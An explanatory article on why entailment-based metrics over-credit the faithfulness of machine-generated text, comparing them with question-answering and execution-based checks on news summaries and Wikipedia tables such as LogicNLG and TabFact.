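# Why entailment-based metrics over-credit the faithfulness of generated text, and how they compare with execution-based checks

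## What it means to check generated text against its source

In natural language generation, a program writes sentences from an input, such as a news article to summarize or a table of election results to describe. Systems built on large neural networks write fluently, but they also write things that the input does not support. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu et al., 2022) reported that about 30% of the summaries from leading systems contained unsupported statements.

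Having people check every sentence is slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic metrics. Some use a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Others turn the sentence into questions and look for the answers in the source. When the source is a table, others translate the sentence into a small program and run it. These methods can score the same sentences very differently, and the classifier's score has often been far higher than the share of sentences that people judge correct.

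### Faithfulness and truth

A text is faithful if its source supports everything in it, whether or not the text is true. Papers about tables often call this fidelity. In *TRUE*, a comparison of metrics across eleven datasets, Honovich and colleagues (2022) judge a text only against its source. They argue that this makes the task better defined, since what people consider true depends on their knowledge and beliefs.

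The two standards can give different results for the same detail. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article never mentioned the year, so the detail is unfaithful on the strict standard. Maynez and colleagues call such additions extrinsic. They call errors that misuse the source's own material intrinsic. For example, another system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but doesn't report that Khan had held it.

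Maynez and colleagues would relax the strict standard to allow an added fact if it is true and makes the summary better. In their study, though, more than 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong, so a rule against all of them would have removed little of value.

The same issue arises when the source is a table. In an example from Li and colleagues, a table gives the name Frank Lino, a birth date, a birthplace in Brooklyn and a photo caption that mentions FBI surveillance. The system wrote that Lino is a criminal defense attorney. The table has no entry for occupation, so the sentence is unfaithful whether or not it is true.

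### Entailment and its three labels

One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. Researchers call the task of recognizing this natural language inference, or NLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for it. They showed workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker might write:

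- "There are animals outdoors", which is definitely true (entailment);
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true (neutral);
- "The pets are sitting on a couch", which is definitely false (contradiction).

To check a generated text, researchers replace the original caption with the source and the new caption with the generated sentence. The sentence counts as faithful only if the source entails it. A neutral sentence fails, as a contradicted one does, because a source that leaves the matter open does not support it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) state these conditions in logical notation in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. For a document D and a sentence s, s is supported when D ⊨ s (D logically implies s) and contradicting when D ⊨ ¬s (D implies that s is false). Neutral sentences meet neither condition.

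Entailment does not quite match faithfulness. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world, and even the easy example depends on knowing that dogs are animals. A classifier trained on such pairs learns a more permissive relation than strict support by the source. People also find the neutral label the hardest to apply consistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the annotators reached 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

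An entailment classifier takes the source and a generated sentence and returns the probability that the source entails the sentence. In the simplest design, the network computes a raw score z, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The metric accepts the sentence if this value exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5, so sentences at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same verdict. A system's score is the share of its sentences that the metric accepts, so each false sentence the metric accepts raises that score.

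### One sentence, three checks

The medal table below comes from *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the LogicNLG benchmark. The original table has a fifth column, for sports.

| Nation | Gold medal | Silver medal | Bronze medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 | 0 |

For example, if the sentence "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico" is correct, changing the 1 to a 2 makes it false.

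**Entailment classifier.** Most language models read a string of words and not a grid, so the table has to become text first. A common method, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TabFact*, used for a classifier called Table-BERT, scans the table row by row and fills in a template. It keeps only the columns that have some link to the sentence. With the nation and gold medal columns, the medal table turns into something like this:

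```
row one's nation is Canada; the gold medal is 3.
row two's nation is Mexico; the gold medal is 2.
row three's nation is Colombia; the gold medal is 1.
```

The classifier reads this text together with the sentence and returns one probability, which should be low. But nothing in the procedure makes the classifier subtract 2 from 3, so it needs to have learned some pattern from its training examples that gives the same result.

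The wording of the flattened table strongly affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues just strung the cells together, Table-BERT got 50.4% of its test statements right, which is no better than guessing between true and false. With the template it got 65.1%. They attribute the improvement to the template's small connecting words, which let BERT, the underlying language model, use what it had learned from ordinary prose.

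**Question-answering check.** This check starts from the generated sentence. As Honovich and colleagues lay out the steps, a model picks a span of the sentence and writes a question to which that span is the answer. Another model answers the question from the source alone. The metric compares the two answers and combines the results over all the questions. For the medal sentence the useful span is "2":

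- Question: How many more gold medals did Canada obtain than Mexico?
- Answer according to the sentence: 2
- Answer from the table: 1

The answers differ, so the check has found the error. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) extended this method from documents to structured data. In one of its examples, the data records that James Craig Watson discovered an asteroid called 101 Helena. For a correct description, the question "Who discovered 101 helena?" gets the answer Watson from the data and scores 1. A garbled description says that a "James Patson" died in California, which leads to a question about where Patson died. The data doesn't contain an answer, so the score is 0.

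Two things can go wrong in the medal case. First, the answering model has to do the subtraction itself, so the check still relies on a neural network to do arithmetic. Second, the false sentence also yields questions that the model will answer correctly. Asked which country Canada beat on gold medals, it will correctly answer Mexico, and a metric that averages over questions will give the sentence partial credit. Honovich and colleagues found texts that earned high scores this way, with one wrong detail among several right ones.

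**Execution-based check.** Here a semantic parser, a system that translates sentences into programs, turns the sentence into a logical form. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logic2Text*, a dataset that pairs 10,753 table descriptions with their logical forms, use a bracketed notation. In that style the medal sentence becomes:

```
eq { diff { hop { filter_eq { all_rows ; nation ; Canada } ; gold medal } ;
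            hop { filter_eq { all_rows ; nation ; Mexico } ; gold medal } } ;
     2 }
```

The program runs from the inside out. The function filter_eq finds the row whose nation is Canada, and hop reads the gold medal cell in that row, which holds 3. The same two steps for Mexico give 2. Then diff subtracts 2 from 3 and gets 1, eq compares 1 with the 2 in the sentence, and the program returns false.

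The calculation involves no probability, so anyone who runs this program on this table will get the same result. Errors can enter earlier, when the parser translates the sentence into a program. Suppose the parser had produced a shorter program that only tests whether Mexico's gold medal cell equals 2. It does, so the program would return true, and the check would accept a false sentence. For this reason, *Logic2Text* checked that its logical forms ran and came out true, then also turned each one back into plain language and asked workers whether it matched the original description.

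Mistranslation is common in practice. Alongside Table-BERT, *TabFact* presents a parser that searches for programs made from about 50 functions. From a sample inspected by hand, *TabFact* estimates that the correct program was among the candidates for fewer than 30% of statements, yet the parser's verdicts were right 65% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so many of the correct verdicts came from incorrect programs.

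### Right names, right numbers, wrong sentence

Every name and number in the false medal sentence appears in the table, including Canada, Mexico and the figure 2, which is Mexico's entry in the gold medal column. The sentence misstates the relation between them, which is not written in any cell, so a metric that looks for matching words does not detect the error.

In ordinary prose too, a sentence can reuse almost all of its source's words and still be false. In one pair from *TRUE*, the first sentence states that Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums on them. The second uses nearly the same words but swaps the two men, so both of its claims are false according to the first.

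Conversely, a true sentence can contain a number that is nowhere in the table. Before LogicNLG, a common way to check table descriptions was to extract simple facts from the sentence, such as (Canada, gold, 3), and look them up. Chen and colleagues show where this method fails. "Colombia has 4 medals in total" is true because 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, but no cell contains a 4, so the lookup rejects the sentence. The extractor gets no simple fact from "Canada obtained the most gold medals."

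### Why tables allow an exact test

Once people agree on what a sentence about a table means, they can calculate whether it is true. They can seldom do this with a sentence about a news article. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest wearer of a green jacket in 1963 and received a sixth jacket in 1986. A summary says that Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans will find this fully supported because they know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers will not. Logic alone can't determine how much knowledge of golf to assume.

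Ding and colleagues gave a separate label to such sentences, which the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. Of the 2,044 summary sentences they annotated, about 9% received this label and about 15% were plainly unfaithful, so counting the borderline sentences as errors would raise the measured error rate by more than half. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous. One of these said that a factory had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which could mean that either the protests or the move took place in 2007.

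Tables also have this problem to some extent. In one *TabFact* example, a statement says that a tennis player won two games, and the evidence is a cell with the score "7-5, 6-4". None of the parser's functions could derive the claim from the score. The exact test covers statements that require only looking up, counting, comparing and calculating, which were the hardest kind for language models of the time to write correctly.

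### TabFact

Most of the table classifiers in this field were trained on TabFact, which contains 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Each statement is labeled entailed or refuted. Chen and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected true statements in two batches. Workers earned 45 cents for writing five plain statements that each restated a single row, and 75 cents for five that had to draw on several rows, with operations such as counting, averaging or finding a maximum. The harder batch supplied 68,031 of the statements, and LogicNLG later took its reference sentences from the true statements in that batch.

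Workers created the false statements by rewriting true ones to contradict the table, while keeping their style and length. They could not simply insert "not" or "never". The instructions give an example based on a table of television contestants, where the true statement is that Ashli Robson was eliminated in episode 4. A false statement that she survived through episode 5 is acceptable. "Ashli was born in Mexico" is unacceptable because the table has no information about where she was born.

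These rules were meant to stop a classifier from spotting false statements by their wording alone. They worked, because a BERT model that saw the statements without the tables scored only 50.5%. Further checks removed about 18% of the true statements and 27% of the false ones for poor quality. In a sample of the remaining statements, chance-corrected agreement between workers was 0.75. People judging about 2,000 held-out statements were right 92.1% of the time.

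TabFact has no neutral label because workers agreed too little on when to use it and confused it with refuted, much as the photo-caption annotators had. A classifier trained on TabFact has therefore seen almost no statements that the table neither supports nor refutes, like the one about Frank Lino's profession. People also wrote TabFact's false examples by carefully editing true sentences, and a text generator may make quite different mistakes.

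### Two acceptance rates

A good metric has a high true-acceptance rate, which is the share of true statements it accepts, and a low false-acceptance rate, which is the share of false statements it accepts. Accepting the true statement "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico" counts toward the first rate, and accepting the false version, with 2 in place of 1, counts toward the second.

A stricter cut-off makes a classifier accept fewer unfaithful texts but also reject more faithful ones. Where they had data to tune on, Honovich and colleagues chose the cut-off that best balanced these two kinds of error. Their main measure, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one.

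Most table papers report plain accuracy for their classifiers, which combines the two rates into one number. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements, a metric that accepts nearly everything can have the same accuracy as one that rejects nearly everything, although they would give the same text generator very different scores.

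## 2019 to 2023: entailment and question-answering checks on summaries

Much of the early work on faithfulness metrics used news summaries rather than tables. Entailment classifiers performed poorly in the first tests, researchers introduced question-answering checks as an alternative, and over the next few years each approach in turn outperformed the other. These results are now dated because the texts came from systems built between about 2017 and 2021. Since 2025, researchers have tested similar metrics on newer text.

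### The first tests of entailment classifiers

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether a classifier could pick a correct summary from several candidates. They used CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights. They took 100 summaries from each of three systems and had nine crowdworkers check each summary against the full article. One system made errors in 8% of its summaries, and the other two in about a quarter.

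A summarization system can produce many candidate summaries of the same article. Falke and colleagues scored each candidate with this formula:

```
score(S) = (1/n) × sum over summary sentences s of
                   [ max over article sentences d of N(d, s) ]
```

Here n is the number of sentences in the summary, and N(d, s) is the classifier's probability that d entails s. The formula takes the maximum because one supporting sentence in the article is enough. It then takes the average because every summary sentence needs support.

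They tried five classifiers on 107 articles that each had both correct and incorrect summaries among five candidates. The system's own first choice was incorrect for 42% of these articles. Two classifiers raised this share, two lowered it to 38% or 39%, and one built on BERT lowered it to 28%. They did not yet have the BERT classifier for the final test, on 100 new articles, so they used ESIM, one of the weaker ones. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. That increase could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the classifier helped.

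A simpler experiment gave the classifiers 373 article sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. ESIM ranked the incorrect sentence first for 32% of the pairs and the BERT classifier for 36%, compared with 16% for people and 50% for random guessing. In one example, the article reported that a home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five classifiers gave an entailment probability of at least 96% to the incorrect summary sentence, in which the home was "built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing".

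Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried to solve the problem with better training data. They wrote rules that turned sentences from news articles into about a million labeled examples. To make a faithful example, a program translated a sentence into another language and back. To make an unfaithful one, it replaced a name, number or pronoun with another, or added or removed "not". They trained BERT on these examples and called the resulting classifier FactCC.

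They labeled the 503 summary sentences in the test set themselves because crowdworkers had disagreed too often. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful sentences a metric accepts and the share of unfaithful sentences it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. FactCC scored 74.2%, while a BERT classifier trained on MultiNLI, a large entailment dataset covering many genres, scored only 51.5%.

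Kryściński and colleagues do not give a false-acceptance rate, but their figures are enough to estimate one. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, put the share of faithful sentences in this data at 85%. Kryściński and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful sentences that the classifier flags with the share of its flags that are right. If r is the share of unfaithful sentences flagged and a is the share of faithful sentences accepted, the MultiNLI classifier's scores give two equations:

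```
balanced accuracy:  (r + a) / 2 = 0.515
F1:                 0.30r / (0.15 + 0.15r + 0.85(1 − a)) = 0.088
```

The solution is r ≈ 0.05 and a ≈ 0.98, so this classifier accepted about 95% of the unfaithful sentences and about 98% of the faithful ones. By the same calculation, FactCC accepted about 37% of the unfaithful sentences and about 85% of the faithful ones.

The 95% figure is based on only about 75 unfaithful sentences. The classifier was also at a disadvantage because Kryściński and colleagues had removed the neutral examples from its training data. Like a classifier trained on TabFact, it was not trained on any statements that the source neither supported nor contradicted.

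FactCC's advantage did not carry over well to other data. On Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, it ranked the incorrect sentence above the correct one 30% of the time, only slightly less often than ESIM. Laban and colleagues later found that it often scored below 65% on summaries from other collections. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of its remaining mistakes involved common sense, which is hard to turn into rules for making training examples.

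### How question-answering checks work

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a check called QAGS. One of their examples is an article about a rugby match in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The article also mentions the retirement of another player, Kevin Sinfield, and the summary wrongly gives the try to Sinfield. QAGS works as follows:

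1. A program picks out ten names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, such as "Kevin Sinfield".
2. A language model writes ten questions for each answer, such as "Who scored their first try of the season?" The program removes duplicates, very short questions and questions that the summary itself doesn't answer. It keeps the 20 that the model considers most probable.
3. A BERT model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary. It either copies a few words from the text or reports that there is no answer. Here it finds "Joel Moon" in the article and "Kevin Sinfield" in the summary.
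4. The program compares the two answers by word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the results over all the questions.

The overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. "Friday" and "Friday afternoon" share one word and contain three in total, so they score 2/3. The two rugby players' names share no words and score 0.

Wang and colleagues compared QAGS scores with human ratings of 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries and found a correlation of 0.55, against 0.30 for the best metric based on word overlap with a reference summary. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reuse much less of the article's wording, the correlation was only 0.17, against 0.13 for the best word-overlap metric.

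Neither comparison included an entailment classifier, but a separate test on Falke and colleagues' 373 sentence pairs did. QAGS ranked the correct sentence higher in 72.1% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for FactCC, 67.6% for ESIM and 64.1% for a BERT entailment classifier. The lead over FactCC amounts to about eight pairs.

This method lets people read the questions and see where it went wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 400 questions about XSum summaries. The answering model got 32.5% of them wrong when it used the article, but under 2% when it used the summary. For another 8%, both answers were right but the wording differed too much. Asked where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, and the pair scored 0. Both kinds of mistake mostly lower the scores of faithful summaries.

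A month later, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) published a very similar check in *FEQA*. It uses the phrase from the summary as the expected answer, so the model only has to answer from the article. They reported that, of the metrics they tried, including entailment classifiers, only FEQA correlated with human judgments on XSum. But in a later test by Laban and colleagues, FEQA did slightly worse on XSum summaries than an entailment classifier that processed the whole article at once.

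Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions in the other direction. Questions written from the summary and answered from the article measure precision, much as in QAGS. Questions written from the article and answered from the summary measure recall, which is how much of the important content the summary covers:

```
precision = average word overlap between the article's answer
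            and the summary's answer
recall    = sum of W(q) × P(summary answers q) / sum of W(q)
QuestEval = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

W(q) is a learned weight for how important question q is. Recall depends only on whether the summary answers the question at all, so "ACL" can count as an answer when the article uses "Association for Computational Linguistics".

QuestEval correlated with expert ratings of faithfulness at 0.42, against 0.20 for QAGS on the same summaries. Its precision component alone reached 0.47, and also did better than the full metric on XSum. Adding recall made QuestEval a better measure of overall summary quality but a slightly worse measure of faithfulness.

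### Asking questions about data

To extend QuestEval to tables and other data, Rebuffel and colleagues needed models that could generate and answer questions about data, but little training material existed. They made their own from collections that pair data with a written description. They used a model trained on ordinary text to generate questions and answers from each description, then paired these with the matching data to train new models, which take the data as a string of text.

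They also replaced word overlap with BERTScore, which compares learned representations of words. Word overlap would treat it as a mismatch if a table listed France as someone's place of birth and the text called that person French.

On WebNLG, a dataset of short descriptions of database facts, Data-QuestEval correlated with human ratings of meaning at 0.74, compared with 0.64 for PARENT, a word-overlap metric that also uses the source data. On WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia infoboxes with biographies and has tables about ten times as large, Data-QuestEval's correlation was only 0.18, though no other metric had a statistically significant correlation.

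Rebuffel and colleagues did not include an entailment classifier. Both datasets also mainly involve restating recorded facts, so the results provide little evidence about sentences that count or compare rows, as in LogicNLG.

### Which approach did better

The evidence already conflicted in 2020. Wang and colleagues found that question answering did slightly better than entailment, while Maynez and colleagues reported that entailment scores followed human judgments of faithfulness better than standard metrics did. Three larger comparisons followed. The first two columns below show average balanced accuracy on six sets of news summaries. The last column shows the area under the ROC curve, times 100, averaged over nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

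| Metric | Laban and colleagues (2021) | Fabbri and colleagues (2021) | *TRUE* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, whole article at once (MultiNLI) | 61.3 | – | – |
| Entailment, sentence by sentence (MultiNLI) | – | 75.7 | – |
| Entailment, SummaC, simple version | 72.1 | 72.8 | 81.4 |
| Entailment, SummaC, trained version | 74.4 | 74.3 | – |
| Entailment, 11-billion-parameter model | – | – | 81.5 |
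| Question answering, QuestEval | 69.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Question answering, QAFactEval | – | 77.8 | – |
| Question answering, Q² | – | – | 80.7 |
| Best combination of both | – | 79.5 | 86.0 |

Laban and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had given entailment classifiers inputs of the wrong length. The classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences but then used to compare a whole article with a whole summary. In one example, the article did not support the last of three summary sentences, yet a classifier given both texts in full returned an entailment probability of 0.91. When it compared the texts sentence by sentence, the best scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. This lowered the average to 0.67 and identified the third sentence as the unsupported one.

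This simple version of SummaC uses the same formula that Falke and colleagues used in 2019, so input length can't explain why their experiment failed. The classifiers had improved since then. With one of the older classifier designs that Falke and colleagues tried, SummaC scored only 56.9%.

Training data also mattered. A classifier trained on MultiNLI alone scored 56.4% on full texts and 70.3% on single sentences. Another, also trained on VitaminC, scored 72.1% on both. VitaminC is a dataset built from factual revisions to Wikipedia, where a small change in the evidence can decide whether a claim is true. The trained version of SummaC gained a little more by using all the scores for each summary sentence instead of only the highest.

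SummaC beat QuestEval on four of the six datasets and roughly tied on a fifth. QuestEval won clearly only on Polytope, by 70.3% to 62.7%. But Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *QAFactEval* that the Polytope labels counted some omissions and additions as factual errors, even though the summaries were largely faithful copies of the article. After they corrected this, both versions of SummaC beat QuestEval on Polytope too. QuestEval may have done better with the original labels because its recall questions lower the score of a summary that leaves things out.

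Fabbri and colleagues then showed that question answering had done poorly partly because of how researchers had built the checks. They varied one component at a time, starting from a best version that scored 77.5% on development data:

- With only names as answers, and not all noun phrases, the score fell to 66.4%. Summaries contained about three names on average, but more than ten noun phrases.
- With a different question writer, it fell as low as 67.0%. The best writer produced long, clumsy questions that stayed close to the summary's wording.
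- With other answering models, it stayed between 75.7% and 77.4%.
- Without the steps that filter out bad questions and give 0 to unanswerable ones, it fell to 67.4%.

The resulting metric, QAFactEval, had the highest average of any single metric, 77.8%, but it outscored the entailment metrics on only three of the six datasets. A different entailment metric scored highest on each of the other three.

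In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues tested dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification as well as summaries, and the entailment and question-answering checks had nearly equal averages. Entailment classifiers did best on four of the five summary datasets and on both fact-verification datasets, though the average excludes fact verification. The question-answering check Q² did best on the remaining summary dataset, two of the three dialogue datasets and the paraphrases, but it uses an entailment model to compare answers. Model size also mattered, since a smaller version of the 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier averaged only 76.8. Honovich and colleagues left text written from tables to future work.

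Entailment checks ran much faster than question-answering checks. On the same hardware, SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute, while the question-answering checks processed 20 to 40. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) also describes question answering as computationally demanding, but easier to interpret.

### Different errors, in both directions

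The two kinds of metric often fail on different texts. In *TRUE*, averaging the scores of Q² and the two best entailment metrics raised the result from 81.5 to 86.0. Honovich and colleagues found that in 85% of the cases where the average was right and at least one of the three metrics was wrong, only one was wrong.

Fabbri and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure, and in both cases a check wrongly rejected a faithful summary. One summary reported that the pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The question-answering check accepted it, but SummaC rejected it, probably because it used words that were not in the article. Another summary stated that a band would perform two shows. SummaC accepted it, but the question about who would perform scored 0 because the answering model could not find the answer.

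The three best metrics in *TRUE* also accepted some unfaithful text. One source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but all three accepted a generated sentence that called it a French word. Honovich and colleagues found subtle errors of this kind in 21 of the 180 difficult cases they inspected. Conversely, entailment metrics rejected faithful conversational replies because they contained harmless personal remarks. Of 80 cases counted as errors for all three metrics, 35 had an incorrect human label.

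None of these three comparisons reports false-acceptance rates, and their main measures would not reveal a metric whose scores are generally too high. The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave the area unchanged but let more false text pass a cut-off of 0.5. Balanced accuracy uses a cut-off, but Laban and colleagues and Fabbri and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset, using labeled examples, so a classifier with inflated scores would get a higher cut-off.

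So a classifier could do well in all three comparisons and still greatly over-credit a new system at the usual cut-off of 0.5. The studies show that entailment classifiers make errors in both directions, but they don't show a general tendency to accept false text. The strongest evidence of such a tendency is the rate of about 95% implied by Kryściński and colleagues' results, and that rate comes from one early classifier on a small test set.

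### The case for plain entailment classifiers

The best entailment metrics in *TRUE* needed either a very large model or many comparisons between sentences. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) set out to show that a plain classifier could do as well. They made three changes to a classifier that read the whole source at once and had 350 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the largest model in *TRUE*.

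Steen and colleagues first changed the training data by adding personal remarks to existing NLI examples without changing the labels, so that the classifier would learn to ignore the remarks. In one conversation, the source compares American pancakes with Scotch pancakes, and the reply is "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". People labeled the reply faithful because they ignored the personal remark, but the source does not entail that the speaker loves pancakes.

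Most earlier metrics used only the probability of entailment. Steen and colleagues also subtracted the probability of contradiction, which gives a score between −1 and 1. A text that the classifier labels neutral scores near 0, and one that it labels contradicted scores near −1.

The last change was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network, normally only during training. Steen and colleagues kept it on during scoring, ran the classifier 15 times on each text and averaged the results. This works like using several slightly different classifiers without having to train each one, and it makes the score less sensitive to the quirks of machine-written text.

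Together, the changes raised the average on *TRUE* from 79.8 to 83.2, higher than any other single metric. On their own, the contradiction score added 1.9 points, the new training data 1.6 and dropout 0.8. Most of the improvement came from dialogue, where one dataset rose from 81.8 to 92.5. The 11-billion-parameter classifier still scored higher on all five summary datasets, so the evidence for these changes is weaker for summaries than the average suggests. In the same month, *TrueTeacher* (2023) took a different approach to improving summary metrics, using large language models to produce the training data.

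The unmodified classifier also wrongly rejected many faithful texts, giving about 2,700 of them an entailment probability near 0. Steen and colleagues found that it had labeled almost all of these neutral, whereas nearly all the texts it labeled contradictory were unfaithful. The contradiction score therefore helps by ranking neutral texts above contradicted ones. This could make results worse when a system adds details the source never mentions, because those are neutral too. On Maynez and colleagues' XSum summaries, where such additions are a known problem, the contradiction score lowered the result by 0.8 points, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

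## 2020: an entailment score and an execution score on the same tables

The studies of summaries compared entailment with question answering because no program can calculate whether a sentence about a news article is true. With tables, researchers could also convert a sentence into a program and run it on the data. In their 2020 work on LogicNLG, the benchmark built from TabFact's true statements, Chen and colleagues applied an entailment classifier and an execution-based check to the same machine-written sentences. On their best system's output, the classifier accepted 76.4% of the sentences and the execution-based check accepted 45.3%. People judged slightly more than 20% to be fully correct.

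The systems in this comparison are now several generations old, but researchers still check statements by running them as programs. For example, *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) uses executable verification to evaluate what large language models write about statistical tables.

### Sentences that need reasoning

A LogicNLG system receives a table and its title and must write sentences that follow logically from the table. "Canada has got 3 gold medals" only restates a cell, but "Canada obtained the most gold medals" requires a comparison. The benchmark has 7,392 Wikipedia tables, mostly about sports, politics and entertainment, with about five reference sentences each. Systems train on 28,450 of these sentences, and another 4,305 are the test set. The sentences average 11 words and have simple grammar, so the task is difficult mostly because of the reasoning.

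Metrics that extract simple facts and look them up fail on such sentences, as the medal table showed. The extractor can get no fact from a claim such as "the most gold medals", which Chen and colleagues call empty extraction. It can also get a true fact that no cell contains, such as Colombia's total of 4 medals, which the metric then rejects. They call this a false negative. Such a metric would penalize the sentences that the benchmark asks for.

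The task is also awkward for language models because they write from left to right. In "Colombia has 2 more silver medals than Canada", the number depends on a country that the model has not yet written. If the model writes 5 instead, it can't go back and correct the number. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with coarse-to-fine generation, in which the model first writes a template with blanks, such as "___ obtained ___ more gold medals than ___", and then writes the full sentence. The template sets the comparison before the model fills in the first blank, but it leaves the second country open. Their best system used this method with the medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model.

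### SP-Acc, the execution score

One of the GPT-2 systems wrote that the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, "played against the Seattle Supersonics 2 time". These are some of the columns of the table it was describing:

| Date | Visitor | Home | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/2 | Golden State Warriors | Seattle Supersonics | 11,461 |
| 12/3 | Orlando Magic | Golden State Warriors | 18,527 |
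| 12/7 | Miami Heat | Golden State Warriors | 19,596 |
| 12/16 | Golden State Warriors | Detroit Pistons | 22,076 |
| 12/17 | Golden State Warriors | Memphis Grizzlies | 10,549 |
| 12/28 | Denver Nuggets | Golden State Warriors | 20,001 |

SP-Acc checks such a sentence in four steps:

1. **Link entities.** The parser matches words in the sentence with cells in the table. Here it should find the two teams, and it should also pick out the number 2.
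2. **Search for programs.** Starting from these items, the parser applies functions such as filtering and counting, adds the results to its list and repeats. The search is breadth-first, which means that it tries all the short programs before any longer ones. Programs that end in true or false become candidates.
3. **Rank the candidates.** A neural network, the ranker, reads the sentence and each candidate program and gives the pair a score between 0 and 1 for how well they match.
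4. **Run the best one.** If the top-ranked program returns true on the table, the metric accepts the sentence.

A correct program for the Seattle sentence would be:

```
eq { count { filter_eq { filter_eq { all_rows ; visitor ; Golden State Warriors } ;
                         home ; Seattle Supersonics } } ;
     2 }
```

The inner filter keeps the three games in which Golden State was the visitor. The outer filter keeps the one game in Seattle. The count is 1 rather than the required 2, so the program returns false and the metric rejects the sentence.

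The number of possible programs grows quickly, so the search needs limits. Chen and colleagues used trigger words to limit the similar parser in TabFact. For example, it considered the "greater than" function only if the sentence contained a word such as "more". The parser kept only candidate programs that used every linked item, and it stopped after about 50 candidates or when programs exceeded seven steps. The search took 2.5 seconds per statement on average.

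The score for a whole system is the share of its sentences that pass:

```
SP-Acc = (1/N) × sum over generated sentences Y of
                 [ 1 if P_best(Y) returns true on the table, otherwise 0 ]
```

N is the number of sentences, and P_best(Y) is the top-ranked program for sentence Y.

The ranker is the weakest part of this design, because nobody had written down the correct programs for it to learn from. Chen and colleagues trained it on LogicNLG's reference sentences, all of which are true. For each sentence, they treated every candidate that returned true as a good match and every candidate that returned false as a bad one:

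```
choose the ranker f that maximizes, on average over training sentences Y,
    mean of f(P, Y) over programs P that return true
  − mean of f(P, Y) over programs P that return false
```

A correct program for a true sentence returns true, so the good group should contain it if the search found it. But the group also contains every incorrect program that happens to return true. A program that returns true on almost any table would nearly always count as a good match. Training on false sentences too would expose such programs, but LogicNLG has no false reference sentences.

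### Spurious programs

Researchers call a program spurious if it gives the right answer without matching the meaning of the sentence. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) illustrates the problem with a table of an athlete's race results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand. A correct program selects the first-place rows, takes the last one and returns its venue. One spurious program finds the longest time in the table, which happens to be from a relay in Thailand. Another takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts one and looks up the venue for 2007. Both return Thailand, but either could fail if the numbers in the table changed.

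Programs that return the right answer for the wrong reason were still a problem in 2023. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) give an example that asks how many nations in an Olympic medal table won more than ten silver medals. The correct answer is 5, but a program that looks up Japan's rank also returns 5.

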